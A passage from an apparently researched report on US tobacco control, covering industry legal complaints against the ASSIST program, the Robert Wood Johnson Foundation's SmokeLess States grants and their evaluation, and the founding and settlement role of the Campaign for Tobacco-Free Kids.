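Washington State's health department spent 360 hours, or nine weeks of one employee's full-time work, supplying more than 5,000 requested pages. Massachusetts hired a half-time lawyer to handle the requests. In Colorado, industry groups obtained more than 6,000 pages and then asked for about 5,000 more that they never collected, which suggests they wanted more than the information.

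The documents also showed which cities the coalitions planned to approach and when, which is why Thomas Briant, a Minneapolis lawyer who reported to the Tobacco Institute, called them a "road map." Retailers could use them to organize against an ordinance before anyone had proposed it.

### How the complaints ended

White and colleagues describe complaints in four states.

| State | Main accusation | Outcome |
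|---|---|---|
| Colorado | The health department and its ASSIST director broke campaign law over a 1994 vote on tobacco taxes | The secretary of state found three minor violations |
| Washington | The health department and its partners used public money for lobbying | The department paid a $2,500 penalty for failing to disclose its funding of four programs |
| Minnesota | Groups with ASSIST money lobbied without registering | The state ethics board dismissed the complaints against 15 of 16 groups; the other had not disclosed $40 |
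| Maine | ASSIST staff lobbied illegally | An assistant attorney general found no evidence that anyone had broken state law |

At the request of Congress, the federal health department's inspector general also reviewed eight reported activities. He found no violation in six and was still looking into another. The eighth was a $1,470 advertisement in New Jersey about banning smoking in casinos. The National Cancer Institute's auditors later decided the expense was proper.

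So the accusations were mostly wrong, and the mistakes that did occur were small for a program of ASSIST's size. Colorado's violations included mentioning the tax proposal in an ASSIST newsletter and paying dues to a coalition that supported the campaign. Washington's health department had broken a disclosure rule.

The main accounts also come from people with a stake in the matter. Former ASSIST staff wrote several of the state histories, and Walter Young, the official named in the complaint, wrote the Colorado one. Young recalls worrying that he might have to mortgage his house to pay for a lawyer. The state's attorney general agreed to represent him only after Young's own lawyer threatened to sue. A federal lawsuit against his department and some of its staff failed for lack of evidence, then failed again on appeal.

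### How far staff censored themselves

A public relations consultant in Washington State told the Tobacco Institute that the objective of alleging illegal lobbying was to produce a "chilling effect" on campaigners and eventually to shrink their programs, so the industry was not necessarily trying to win. *Tobacco industry allegations of "illegal lobbying" and state tobacco control* (Bialous, Fox and Glantz, 2001) examined whether this worked, using interviews with the ASSIST project managers at the health departments of all 17 states and records from the National Cancer Institute, health advocates and the industry.

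The industry had filed formal complaints in four states, and policy work there slowed for a time. Managers in 11 of the 17 states reported some self-censorship, including at least seven states where the industry had filed no formal complaint. Staff in states the industry had not targeted also learned its tactics and prepared for similar accusations.

The study depends on what managers chose to report, and it does not show how many laws failed to pass because of the caution. Managers whose programs had disappointing results had a reason to blame the industry. The rules themselves may also have caused some of the caution, because they kept changing and staff often thought they were stricter than they were. Even one of the industry's own advocates, sending documents to Philip Morris, admitted that she could not tell where education ended and lobbying began.

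But the industry's papers support the managers' account. Briant tracked ASSIST groups in Minnesota by telephoning the cities they planned to approach. He reported that the groups were contacting fewer cities, and thought the records requests might be one reason. In November 1995 he wrote that the state had put the entire project on hold during the investigation, including grants it had already approved. In Washington State, the Tobacco Institute learned that the coalition had decided not to contact legislators directly while the legislature was in session, though it continued to work on local ordinances. These men also had an interest in telling their clients that the tactics were working, but they described much the same effect as the ASSIST managers, who were on the opposite side.

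It did not always last. In 1997 health groups in Minnesota, including the ASSIST coalitions, won a strong law on sales to minors without preemption. Maine's program had learned from the other states by the time it received its own large records request in November 1996. Its staff invited television crews to film them searching through boxes, and the coverage turned to harassment by the tobacco industry.

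Colorado's loss was more serious. In a spring 1993 poll, 72 percent of voters supported raising the cigarette tax by 50 cents a pack, but in November 1994 only 40 percent voted for it. Young puts part of the blame on the legal fights, but the industry also spent more than $5 million campaigning against the tax, mostly on television and radio. It is impossible to say how much each contributed to the drop.

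### Were foundation grantees targets too?

There is far less evidence of legal attacks on groups over their foundation money. The clearest case involving RWJF comes from the same campaign in Colorado. The Coalition for a Tobacco-Free Colorado had applied to SmokeLess States for money for a public education campaign in the fall of 1994, just before the tax vote. The coalition was a private charity, but it kept its files, including the application to RWJF, at the state health department. Lawyers for the Tobacco Institute sued to see the files, and the court ruled that they were public records.

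On July 12, 1994, a Washington law firm wrote to RWJF that the timing of the education campaign was "no coincidence" and that the grant could have "adverse tax consequences for the foundation." A few days later, a Colorado lawyer warned media companies and advertising firms that they might not get their money back if they bought advertisements for the coalition or RWJF. He threatened to complain to the IRS and to seek an injunction. White and colleagues do not report that anyone carried out either threat.

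RWJF does not seem to have given in. The Independence Institute, a free-market think tank in Colorado, reports that the coalition received $1 million from SmokeLess States that year. The institute puts "educational" in quotation marks, and its suspicion is reasonable, because a campaign about the harm of smoking would probably have helped the tax proposal. Under section 4945, however, whether the advertisements were lobbying depends on what they contained. They were lobbying if they told people to vote for the tax, but probably not if they warned about smoking without mentioning the tax, even in October of an election year.

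In 1995 a consultant to the Tobacco Institute noted that the Washington State branch of Doctors Ought to Care had almost $200,000 from SmokeLess States and was also an ASSIST contractor. The consultant thought the overlap might reveal "exploitable" conflicts of interest, but the complaint that followed was about public money.

A wider review, *Intimidation against advocates and researchers in the tobacco, alcohol and ultra-processed food* industries (2024), found reports of industry complaints to authorities in nine of its sources (about 14 percent). Some complaints in the United States alleged illegal lobbying, and the review links these to the industry's success in restricting lobbying by publicly funded groups.

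Foundation-funded groups may have been harder to attack. Public records laws generally do not apply to private charities, and the industry got the Colorado coalition's files only because they were in a government office. A complaint about a foundation would normally go to the IRS, which keeps tax matters confidential, so some complaints may never have become public. But the known cases are few, and the study of the 17 ASSIST states cannot show whether RWJF's grantees censored themselves in the same way.

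## How did SmokeLess States turn grants into state laws, and did it work?

In 1993 RWJF's trustees authorized $10 million for SmokeLess States, which grew into the foundation's largest tobacco program. The staff had recommended paying for coalitions that the tobacco industry would find hard to influence. RWJF originally wanted fewer children to start smoking, fewer people to continue, and more of the public to see tobacco as part of health care reform. These aims had little to do with legislation.

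The first grants went to coalitions in 19 states in 1994. Most had no federal money from ASSIST, though Colorado and Washington had grants from both programs. The West Virginia coalition trained teenagers as antismoking advocates and paid for local chapters around the state. The New Jersey coalition helped towns write ordinances on vending machines and sales to minors. In Kentucky, where tobacco brought in 23 percent of farm revenue, the coalition used disability law to persuade an arts center and a fairground hall to ban smoking indoors.

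In 1996 the trustees added money and told the coalitions to focus on state and local legislation. In 2000 they added more money and limited the grants to policy work on taxes, smoke-free air and insurance coverage for treatment. At its peak the program supported coalitions in 42 states. By the time it ended in June 2004, it had paid for 48 statewide coalitions, one in the District of Columbia and one in Tucson, Arizona.

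The total cost of SmokeLess States is uncertain. RWJF's report on the program's results, which Open Philanthropy quotes at length, says the trustees authorized about $88 million. *The SmokeLess States Program* (Gerlach and Larkin, 2005) gives $99 million "authorized in grants since 1992", and the outside review that RWJF commissioned in 2009 gives $104 million. The first two figures are both authorizations, so unspent money alone doesn't explain the gap between them. The totals may differ in whether they include the national office, the evaluations or a special $8 million fund, but none of these sources explains the differences.

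Whichever figure is right, each coalition received little money. Over ten years, $99 million comes to about $200,000 a year for each of the 50 coalitions, while ASSIST spent about $1.3 million a year per state.

### What a coalition had to do for its grant

RWJF paid the American Medical Association, the main professional body for doctors, to run a national office for the program. Coalitions applied to the office and competed for grants. In the 2000 round, a coalition that was ready to campaign could ask for $500,000 to $1.5 million over up to three years, according to the office's conference abstract, *SmokeLess States*. A weaker coalition could ask for up to $200,000 for one year to strengthen itself. During their grants, winners could also compete for a share of the $8 million special fund.

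Applicants to SmokeLess States did not have to be government agencies, and Sparks points out that it was the only national program that paid for coalitions led from outside state health departments. ASSIST and a similar CDC program called IMPACT worked through the departments, whose staff answer to the governor. A governor who disliked a campaign could not cut off a grant from RWJF.

Each coalition also needed a plan for seeking a higher cigarette tax, an indoor smoking ban, or coverage of tobacco addiction treatment for state employees or people on Medicaid, the public insurance program for the poor. This requirement kept coalitions from spending the whole grant on general health education. RWJF ran workshops to teach them how to advocate for policies.

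The coalitions then had to find matching funds to pay for lobbying. According to Sparks, RWJF at first encouraged this and eventually insisted on it. Much of the money came from the Cancer Society, the Heart Association and the Lung Association, which also housed many of the coalitions. This gave the three charities a great deal of influence, because a coalition would have had trouble raising its match without them.

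Bill Godshall, who ran Smokefree Pennsylvania, thinks the charities had too much influence. In Vocalek's *The SmokeLess States Program*, a discussion on an e-cigarette forum, he says he applied in 1994 on behalf of Pennsylvania's existing coalition, and that the three charities then left the coalition and submitted a rival application. RWJF rejected both and asked for a joint one. He says the charities refused to cooperate and got the grant anyway.

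Godshall was a losing applicant, and he later fought the same charities over e-cigarettes. He also claims that RWJF's real aim was to help Johnson & Johnson, whose stock it owned, take over the nicotine market, but he offers no evidence beyond the stock. His story about Pennsylvania is still plausible, because a funder that needed someone else to pay for lobbying had good reason to prefer charities that could.

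### Montana raises its tax from 18 to 70 cents

In RWJF's own history of its tobacco work, James Bornemeier says the SmokeLess States coalition in Montana helped organize the effort that raised the state's cigarette tax from 18 to 70 cents a pack in 2003. *Tobacco Control Policy Making in Montana 1979-2005* (Torrijos and Glantz, 2005) follows the tax bill almost vote by vote, which makes Montana a good case to examine.

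For fiscal 2002, the CDC's *Montana Highlights* lists $349,174 from RWJF through the American Medical Association. That was 18 percent of the $1.9 million available for tobacco control in the state. The CDC gave $875,000, the state $502,165 and the American Legacy Foundation $178,282. The state's contribution had been $3.5 million a year until Governor Judy Martz cut it. Martz, a Republican who took office in 2001, had close ties to tobacco lobbyists and had pledged not to raise taxes.

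Health groups first bypassed her by appealing directly to voters. In November 2002 they put a measure on the ballot to reserve 32 percent of Montana's payments from the Master Settlement Agreement for preventing tobacco use. Their committee raised $99,015 in cash, including $40,000 from the Cancer Society and $30,000 from the Heart Association. RWJF left this kind of work to its partners. The measure won with 65 percent of the vote.

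That same month, the three charities paid for a poll of 602 registered voters, 69 percent of whom said they would support raising the cigarette tax to $1.50 to pay for health programs. The charities published the result on December 11, less than a month before the legislature met. At a hearing on January 27, 2003, 34 people spoke in favor of higher cigarette taxes, many of them representing health groups. Jerome Anderson, a lobbyist for R.J. Reynolds, replied that smokers already paid their fair share and that a large increase would encourage smuggling.

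Legislators introduced eight bills to raise the cigarette tax by 42 cents to $1.50, and all eight failed. The tax went up through a different bill, Senate Bill 407, which had started as the governor's plan to cut income taxes and replace the revenue with a sales tax aimed mostly at tourists. It had nothing to do with cigarettes until March 12, when a subcommittee of three senators, facing a projected state deficit of $232 million, rewrote it to add 52 cents a pack for two years. They expected the increase to bring in $28 million a year.

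The Senate passed the bill 25 to 24 on March 20. The Republican leader then sent it back to committee because he wanted the 34 votes needed to override a veto. To win over Democrats, senators delayed the income tax cut by a year and made the cigarette tax permanent. The new version passed 35 to 15. Martz threatened a veto and said she would rather tax restaurant meals, but the House approved the bill 51 to 49 on April 15, and she signed it on April 30.

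The Cancer, Heart and Lung groups wrote afterward that the increase would probably have failed without the budget crisis, because most legislators simply wanted the revenue. Even the health organizations that testified for the bill in the House talked mainly about paying for medical services.

But the campaigners did have some effect. Doug Mood, the Republican speaker of the House, said his party disliked raising taxes but expected "anti-tobacco interests" to put an increase on the ballot if the legislature did nothing. The vote in November had made that threat credible. Republicans also worried that a ballot measure would give them less say over the money.

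The effect of RWJF's money is much harder to see. The CDC lists only the grant's total. The grant could have paid for staff, organizing and public education, which would have made the charities' lobbying more effective. Torrijos and Glantz do not mention RWJF or SmokeLess States in their account of the tax bill. This is weak evidence that the grant had no effect, because Glantz was a leading critic of the foundation, and his earlier book on California does not list the program the foundation funded there either.

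The health groups went to the ballot anyway. In November 2004, five months after SmokeLess States ended, voters raised the tax by another dollar, to $1.70. *Taking on Tobacco* (Barber, 2006) reports that the Cancer Society helped pay for that campaign and for similar ones in Colorado and Oklahoma.

### What RWJF claimed

RWJF's report on the program credits the coalitions' campaigns with these results:

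- higher cigarette taxes in 35 states, by an average of 51.3 cents a pack and by $1 or more in five of them
- smoke-free legislation in 10 states
- rules to restrict young people's access to tobacco in 13 states
- the defeat or blocking of preemption bills by eight coalitions, and the full or partial repeal of preemption in four states
- at least $10 million from the Master Settlement Agreement for tobacco programs

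In 2000 RWJF also set a goal of doubling combined state and federal tobacco taxes by 2005, and it reports that the SmokeLess States met that goal by 2003.

Some of the counts depend on definitions. The report elsewhere lists only seven states that banned smoking in all workplaces, including restaurants and bars: California, Connecticut, Delaware, Maine, Massachusetts, New York and Rhode Island. The other three presumably passed weaker laws. Even seven may be too high, because under a stricter definition Delaware passed the first comprehensive state law in 2002, which would exclude California's earlier law.

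The local figures are further apart. According to RWJF's report, 1,500 counties, cities and towns passed strong smoke-free ordinances. Sparks, using a count by Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights, gives 461 municipalities with smoke-free laws for workplaces, restaurants or bars in April 2006, of which only 135 covered all three. RWJF must have used a looser definition of "strong".

A bigger problem is that the list includes only victories. Montana counts as one of the 35 states that raised taxes, but the list omits two defeats there. The same legislature diverted about 65 percent of the settlement money that voters had just reserved for prevention, and it passed a preemption law that stood until the state's supreme court struck it down in December 2004. The $10 million from the settlement is also a tiny share of what the companies agreed to pay.

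There is also little to compare the 35 states with, because 48 states had a coalition at some point. Almost any state that raised its cigarette tax in those years would have been a SmokeLess State. Open Philanthropy's reviewer complained repeatedly that RWJF makes strong claims of this kind in its reports but rarely explains how a coalition brought about a particular law.

### Tucson

The Tucson program, Full Court Press, is unusual because its evaluators measured smoking as well as policy. It aimed to reduce smoking among seventh and eighth graders, but it probably reached older students too because it relied on media coverage and changes to laws and school rules.

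| Grades | Smokers in 1996 | Smokers in 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 and 8 | 20.0% | 13.1% |
| 9 and 10 | 24.3% | 17.0% |
| 11 and 12 | 28.6% | 20.8% |

Even the oldest group's smoking rate fell by 27 percent, against a target of 10 percent. The evaluators estimated that more than 1,000 high school students had quit or never started because of the program, at a cost of about $3,789 each. They compared this with an estimate of $4,270 for each person who quits when doctors follow the federal guideline on treating smokers (both figures are in 2000 dollars).

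However, the study had no control group. The evaluators acknowledged this and said they had to use assumptions to rule out other explanations, of which there were several. Smoking among high school students nationwide rose until 1997 and then began to fall. Arizona set up its own tobacco program during the 1990s, and cigarette prices jumped after the Master Settlement Agreement in November 1998.

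The cost estimate depends on how many of the students credited to the program would have avoided smoking anyway. If 11 percent would have, the program's cost advantage over the guideline disappears. If half would have, the real cost doubles to about $7,600 for each student the program kept from smoking. Some of the teenagers who had not started by 2000 may also have started later, which would raise the cost further. Data from a similar city without the program would have helped the evaluators roughly estimate how many students to subtract.

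### The national evaluation

In 2001, seven years after the first grants, RWJF funded a national evaluation by Chaloupka's team. The team tracked news coverage of tobacco, legislative activity on tobacco, and the strength of each state's tobacco control effort. It then studied how these affected one another and whether the coalitions' work had influenced them (Tworek, Sandoval and Chaloupka, *Tracking Tobacco Legislation*, 2010).

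Chaloupka found that funding for a coalition was associated with more legislative activity, particularly on taxes and smoke-free air, and with more enacted policies. It was also associated with higher cigarette taxes, stronger state smoke-free laws and reductions in cigarette consumption. RWJF's summary does not give the size of these associations. Open Philanthropy's reviewer also noted that the summary does not explain how Chaloupka reached his conclusions.

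More legislative activity can mean more failed bills, as it did in Montana, where nine proposals produced one tax increase. The finding that funded states had stronger tobacco control efforts is partly circular, because the measure of strength includes a state's resources, which a grant increases.

Strength and laws do not always go together either. *Master Settlement Agreement (MSA) Spending and Tobacco Control Efforts* used a similar index to track states from 1999 to 2006. Massachusetts and Rhode Island were among the four that did worst, because of cuts to funding and staff and a sharp drop in outreach, but RWJF counts both among its seven smoke-free states.

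The evidence that the policies reduced smoking is stronger than the evidence that RWJF's grants caused the policies. ASSIST's evaluators scored every state's policies and compared the changes with cigarette sales. When a state's score rose from the 25th percentile to the 75th, consumption fell by 0.57 packs per person per month, mostly because of higher prices. Sparks explains that an economist can track cigarette sales after a tax rises, but it is much harder to show that a coalition changed the political climate enough for the tax to pass. She favors more money for coalitions but calls the quantitative evidence for their work slim.

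In 2009, RWJF commissioned a review led by George Grob, a former deputy inspector general of the federal health department. His team compared RWJF's grants to state coalitions with the laws that states passed. They could match the overall level of funding to the overall increase in the number of laws, but could not match funding to particular tax increases or smoke-free laws. They said this was unsurprising because a state law depends on many things that no funder controls.

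Spending on SmokeLess States and the number of state tobacco laws both grew from the mid-1990s, but this is very weak evidence that the program led to the laws. Cigarette prices and public support for smoking bans also grew in that period, and any two things that grow over the same years will be correlated.

The reviewers also tried to divide the credit for lower smoking in proportion to what each funder had spent, but gave up. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's *The Tobacco Campaigns* (2011) concludes that nobody can assign a fair share of the results to RWJF or any other leading funder, and compares the task to working out how much of a winning football team's score belongs to the coach. Comparing states with and without RWJF grants could help isolate the foundation's effect, but it funded nearly every state, which made such a comparison almost impossible.

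### Which states won grants

States still differed in how much money they received and when, and an evaluation can use those differences. But RWJF did not award the money at random. A strong coalition could write a better application and raise its matching funds more easily, and it might have won new laws without a grant. Coalitions also had reason to apply when they saw a chance of passing a law. The special fund could have added to this problem if it sent extra money to states where a law was already close to passing. Grants would then be correlated with new laws even if they had not helped pass them.

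The bias may have been in the opposite direction in the first round. Most of RWJF's first 19 grants went to states that the National Cancer Institute had not picked for ASSIST. If those states began with weaker coalitions, simply comparing funded states with unfunded ones would understate what the grants achieved. But by 2000 every state could apply, and applicants had to present a plan for winning policy changes, so the later results probably make the program look better than it was. Comparing applicants that narrowly won with ones that narrowly lost would have removed much of the bias.

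### What else was raising taxes and clearing the air

The SmokeLess States coalitions always worked alongside other funded programs. By the mid-1990s, every state had money from either ASSIST or IMPACT, according to *Strengthening Traditional Tobacco Control Measures*, a chapter of an Institute of Medicine report. Both programs also paid for state coalitions, often with the same charities as members.

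A few states also had large programs of their own. California's budget was $53.4 million in 1995–96, even after falling 60 percent in six years. That one year's budget was more than half of what RWJF authorized for SmokeLess States nationwide over a decade. Massachusetts spent more per resident than any other state in the mid-1990s. RWJF lists both states as smoke-free successes, but its grants can have been only a small part of the reason.

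In *The Impact of Tax and Smoke-Free Air Policy Changes*, Chaloupka, Levy and Huang (2011) review these programs and say it is impossible to isolate the full effect of funding any one of them. They add that money for one program often brought in money for another. For example, a SmokeLess States coalition might win a higher tax, which might then pay for a state program that campaigned for smoke-free laws. RWJF would deserve some, but not all, of the credit for those laws. This caution is more credible because Chaloupka's own evaluation had linked the grants to stronger policies.

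Sparks thinks it is reasonable to assume that most of the new laws would not have passed without citizens' campaigns, because legislators strengthen tobacco policy only when an organized public demands it. Montana's experience supports only part of this. Its legislators raised the cigarette tax because they needed money, which they would have needed even without an anti-smoking campaign. But they chose to tax cigarettes rather than restaurant meals, as the governor wanted, after two years in which health groups had published polls, filled hearings and beaten the governor at the ballot box. SmokeLess States probably helped most in situations like this, by paying for a coalition to be in place before the legislature had a reason to act.

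## Why was the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids created, and how did it change the movement's agenda?

RWJF's state coalitions could campaign for a cigarette tax in Montana, but they could not answer the tobacco industry every day in Washington and the national press. The industry had a permanent office for that work, the Tobacco Institute, while its opponents had the three big charities' Coalition on Smoking OR Health and some small groups funded by members' donations. Joe Marx, a spokesman for RWJF, later told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that "we were like Afghan rebels shooting darts at Russian tanks," because the movement had no well-financed central source of communications, advocacy and policy research.

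In February 1996 RWJF and the Cancer Society announced a new organization to do this work, CTFK, first called the National Center for Tobacco-Free Kids. RWJF had been interested in such a center since before the summer of 1995, which may be why some accounts give 1995 as the founding year. Open Philanthropy lists four goals for the organization: a national strategy to reduce youth smoking, a media center to counter the industry's promotion, technical help for state and local groups, and support from a wider range of national organizations.

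### Partners and a marketing executive

By the launch, RWJF had promised at least $20 million over five years and the Cancer Society up to $10 million (Lawton 1996, *Center To Target Tobacco Use by Youths*). The Heart Association pledged $1 million, and the American Medical Association, the Kaiser Family Foundation and several others promised smaller sums. Lawton does not list the Lung Association among the donors. By October, pledges totaled $33 million, about 60 percent of it from RWJF.

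Besides money, the charities brought members, a public reputation, and the ability to pay for lobbying, which RWJF would not fund. From the start, CTFK planned to lobby in Washington and the states.

CTFK's first president was William Novelli, who had co-founded the public relations agency Porter/Novelli and then worked for the relief charity CARE. He planned to use the tobacco companies' own marketing methods against them. The group's first campaign, in August 1996, put photographs of members of Congress in newspapers and asked whether they would "stand by America's kids" by supporting President Clinton's limits on tobacco advertising. Novelli also told Marchetti that he wanted to persuade advertising agencies to stop working for cigarette companies. His deputy was Matthew Myers, a lawyer who had lobbied Congress on tobacco since the 1980s and who later succeeded him as president.

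### What the money bought

RWJF made three grants to CTFK: $20 million in 1996, $50 million in 1999 and $14 million in late 2004. As of 2005, the second was the largest grant the foundation had made to one organization. The three grants add up to $84 million, which matches the total in the Philanthropy Roundtable's *Campaigning Against Tobacco* but is $11 million less than Open Philanthropy's figure of $95 million. The Cancer Society and the Heart Association pledged $11 million at the start, so the larger figure may include their money. The Bridgespan Group's 2017 estimate of $127 million allows for inflation. Converting the three grants to 2017 dollars gives about $123 million, so that estimate fits the $84 million total better.

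In 2005 about a third of CTFK's $15 million budget went to communications, which included advertising and publicizing research. A quarter went to building a network of supporters. CTFK had identified 350,000 of them online and linked the 150 most active through a private website called Smart Talk. Another 15 percent paid for policy research. Myers said that if a state was debating a tobacco tax, his staff could estimate its effects, including those on Medicaid costs, within an hour.

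Myers thought research was of little use without this kind of publicity. If RWJF had paid only for the 2005 study of state spending on prevention, he said, "four scientists would've seen it." CTFK's press release on the study for New York got so much attention that a legislative committee asked him to present the findings.

CTFK was never the biggest advertiser against smoking. The American Legacy Foundation, which the Master Settlement Agreement had created, had a budget of $160 million, more than ten times CTFK's. But its president, Cheryl Healton, said a strict rule kept it from lobbying. "Much of what they do, we can't do," she said of CTFK.

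### Why children came first

Teenage smoking was rising when CTFK began. Nearly 35 percent of teenagers described themselves as smokers in 1995, up from 27.5 percent in 1991. Youth smoking was also the easiest issue on which to challenge the industry. The Bridgespan Group's *The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids* (2025) calls it a "politically palatable entry point" to the wider issue. CTFK took over this focus from its founder, RWJF, whose trustees had chosen it in 1991, and from the FDA, which proposed a rule about young people in 1995.

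Stanton Glantz, a professor of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, thought the focus on children was a mistake. He had helped make thousands of internal industry documents public and was the best-known advocate of local campaigns. In a Multinational Monitor interview, *What's Good for Tobacco is Bad for Public Health* (1998), he argued that telling children not to smoke subtly supports the industry's message that smoking is for adults. Teenagers copy adults, he said, so the way to reduce teenage smoking is to show adults rejecting tobacco. He wanted advertisements aimed at everyone, more education about secondhand smoke and a couple of billion dollars in federal money for community programs.

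Glantz gave reasons but no data in that interview. RWJF's research supports him in part, since it favored taxes on all smokers over limits on sales to minors. But youth smoking, which had been rising, fell after CTFK took up the subject. The share of eighth graders who had tried cigarettes dropped from 49 percent in 1996 to 28 percent in 2004. Higher prices probably explain some of that decline, and Joel London, a spokesman for the CDC's smoking office, said he had no proof that nonprofit groups caused it. A Philip Morris spokeswoman gave CTFK part of the credit, though a cigarette company may have an interest in saying that its critics have already succeeded.

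The focus on children also limited CTFK's policies less than its name suggests. After 1998 it pressed the states for higher taxes, protection from secondhand smoke, and money for prevention and help with quitting, all of which affect adults. CTFK used its focus on children mainly to argue for these policies.

### Where this left local groups

Lawton reported that CTFK would keep a database of local activists and give technical help and money to people fighting the industry's bills in state legislatures. It did not plan to support community programs to prevent smoking. Under this arrangement, the national office would supply and mobilize local campaigners, who had no obvious way to decide what it asked for. The division of labor was partly sensible, because RWJF was already paying for state coalitions. Healton, whose own organization bought national television time, described CTFK as the more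 grassroots of the two.

Groups that had fought the industry for decades with little help saw the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (CTFK) differently. Doctors Ought to Care had between $45,000 and $150,000 a year, while pledges to CTFK averaged $6.6 million. Alan Blum, who founded the doctors' group, called it "the Beavis and Butthead of this movement." Its executive director, Eric Solberg, suspected that foundations found it too radical and preferred a more mainstream group. Michael Pertschuk, a former chairman of the Federal Trade Commission who trained activists, was more grateful. He said most foundations were nervous about such a formidable opponent, and that those willing to take on the industry deserved "a lot of credit."

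Glantz favored local work because, although the industry could outspend its opponents anywhere, its extra spending soon stopped making much difference in a town, and advocates could usually raise enough to win. He argued that the industry's advantage grew with the size of the jurisdiction. He accepted that it was "not an irrational position" to want one national law instead of hundreds of local ones, even if that meant some concessions. CTFK existed to work at the national level, so his argument applied to its basic design.

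### Who may speak for a movement?

In April 1997, less than a year after CTFK opened, the argument shifted from strategy to authority. The cigarette companies wanted a national settlement of the states' lawsuits, and were willing to pay large sums and accept regulation in return for protection from lawsuits. Tobacco control groups had united in condemning an earlier round of secret talks when it became public in the summer of 1996, according to Bloch, Daynard and Roemer (1998). Glantz says public health groups agreed that October not to enter a deal.

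On April 3, 1997, Myers joined state attorneys general and trial lawyers at a Virginia hotel to meet the heads of Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds. The talks became public less than two weeks later. That summer, Multinational Monitor reported that colleagues had begged Myers to stay out of the talks.

The White House insisted that Myers take part so that somebody would present the public health view, according to the introduction to Frontline's interview *Matthew Myers*. The movement had not chosen him by vote or at a meeting. Myers says he told the companies he was not there on anybody's behalf. That night he asked CTFK's president to arrange a call with the heads of several health organizations, including the Cancer Society, the Heart Association, the American Medical Association and the American Academy of Pediatrics. He asked them whether other people should attend. They hoped he would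 keep attending while they decided.

Myers did consult other organizations, but only four of them, and only after the first meeting. Three of the four had helped fund CTFK, so he was largely consulting the campaign's backers.

Many advocates objected to closed-door talks or said that no one person or group could represent such a varied movement. Bloch and colleagues write that a majority thought it was wrong for tobacco control groups to negotiate with the industry in secret. Others answered that the talks would go ahead anyway and that Myers was a good person to take part. The claim about a majority rests on the writers' own impression, and they were not neutral. Bloch was an officer of a coalition that opposed the deal, and Daynard, a co-author, had represented people suing the industry.

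CTFK defended its part in the settlement discussions. In *Statement*, Novelli and Myers (1997) said they were there to make sure the companies and attorneys general heard the views of the public health community, and that everyone else could review any proposal later. On May 7, CTFK and four health organizations added in *Statement About Tobacco Settlement Discussions* (Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, 1997) that taking part did not oblige them to accept the result. They also set out six principles, including that the industry's victims should keep their right to seek compensation.

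The agreement announced on June 20 would have given the companies broad protection from lawsuits. Myers nevertheless called it "the single most fundamental change in the history of tobacco control," and a CTFK spokesperson said the organization would urge Congress to support the package. Myers later told Frontline that he had neither signed nor endorsed the agreement and had called it flawed, which is hard to reconcile with CTFK's statements in June. CTFK's stance had shifted by August, when its *Position of the National Center for Tobacco-Free Kids on the Agreement* (1997) called for the White House to strengthen the deal. Because CTFK had helped write the agreement, it was badly placed to review it afterward as an outsider.

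One clause that drew particular suspicion set aside $500 million a year for anti-smoking advertising, to go to nonprofit groups with a record in such campaigns. Critics called this a payoff to CTFK. Myers replied that he had written the wording himself, based on what made such campaigns work, and that CTFK would take none of the money. Protesters from a group linked to Ralph Nader still picketed its office with fliers showing Myers and Novelli as "WANTED FOR SELLING OUT THE PUBLIC'S HEALTH."

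Two rival coalitions formed. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids organized ENACT (Effective National Action to Control Tobacco), which included most of the large national health charities and medical societies and was willing to consider a bill with some legal protection for the industry. The other coalition, Save Lives, Not Tobacco, rejected any such protection. It had very little money, but more than 350 national, state and local groups eventually joined. The Lung Association was the only large national health organization to oppose legal protection unequivocally.

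Organizations whose leaders sided with CTFK were also divided. The American Medical Association was a prominent member of ENACT, but its governing body, which represents ordinary doctors, clearly opposed special legal protection. This is the strongest evidence against Myers's claim to have consulted enough people, because it shows that the heads of the big organizations could not speak for all their own members, let alone for outside groups.

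Pertschuk took Myers's side in his book *Smoke in Their Eyes*, the subject of Washington Monthly's *What Were They Smoking* (2001). He thought the movement's leaders, "heroes all," had wasted the opportunity of a lifetime because they could not agree on what they wanted. He saw Glantz as a crusader who could not compromise, but he also admitted that Myers had failed to keep other important advocates informed. One activist told him that when CTFK was silent, Glantz filled the void.

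In *Smoke in their eyes*, a review of Pertschuk's book, Shatenstein did not doubt Myers's intentions. He complained that Pertschuk passed over the main issue, Myers's decision, made alone and in secret, to attend the first meeting. CTFK was not yet well established, and many former allies felt betrayed. The book also lacks an account from Glantz, a serious gap given how much Pertschuk blames him for.

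Later events partly supported both sides. The Senate dropped the resulting bill in June 1998, and the FDA had to wait until 2009 for the power over tobacco that the deal would have given it. Glantz had wrongly expected the Supreme Court to uphold the agency's existing rule. But the opponents were right that advocates could get some of what the deal offered without protecting the industry from future lawsuits. Four states had done so by May 1998, settling their own lawsuits for $36 billion, and some had also won limits on marketing.

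Myers had a reasonable case for taking part in the talks. In his court testimony, *Written Direct* (Myers, 2005), he said he had tried to base the health terms on the problems that were most pressing according to the field's leaders and published research. He didn't need a mandate to do that, and nobody could have polled hundreds of groups in a few days. But he could have told the groups about the talks before they learned of them from reporters.

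None of these accounts describes RWJF directing Myers. The foundation influenced events less directly, by paying for a national office with a prominent lawyer whom politicians could call and no members who could vote him out. A group that depended on activists' donations might have lost much of its income after the spring of 1997, but CTFK received $50 million from RWJF two years later.

### The 2009 law

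CTFK spent the next decade working for the law that gave the FDA authority over tobacco, and Congress passed it after several failed attempts. According to Myers's official biography (*Matthew L. Myers, President*, U.S. House of Representatives, 2019), CTFK led the effort. RWJF's outside reviewers more modestly describe CTFK as a key adviser that helped build support for the bill. Open Philanthropy notes that the reviewers give no details of how CTFK did this.

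The most specific claim comes from a critic, the physician Joel Nitzkin, who said in Democracy Now!'s *Up in Smoke*, a July 2009 broadcast, that Philip Morris and CTFK had negotiated the bill between them. He thought the company knew exactly what it wanted and that CTFK's negotiators did not understand the science of tobacco. If he is right about the negotiations, CTFK was at least as important as its supporters say, and it had again bargained with a cigarette company on behalf of public health. But he seems to have judged the negotiators partly from the text of the bill, which cannot show who wrote each part. CTFK clearly campaigned for the law for years. Proving that it was decisive would require drafts of the bill or accounts from the legislators who changed their votes, and RWJF's reviewers cite neither.

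### From one large donor to another

RWJF's last grant to CTFK came to less than $5 million a year, down from $10 million. William Corr, CTFK's executive director, said in 2005 that because of RWJF's support, the organization had never built a very active fundraising department. He planned to approach companies, other foundations and the public by mail.

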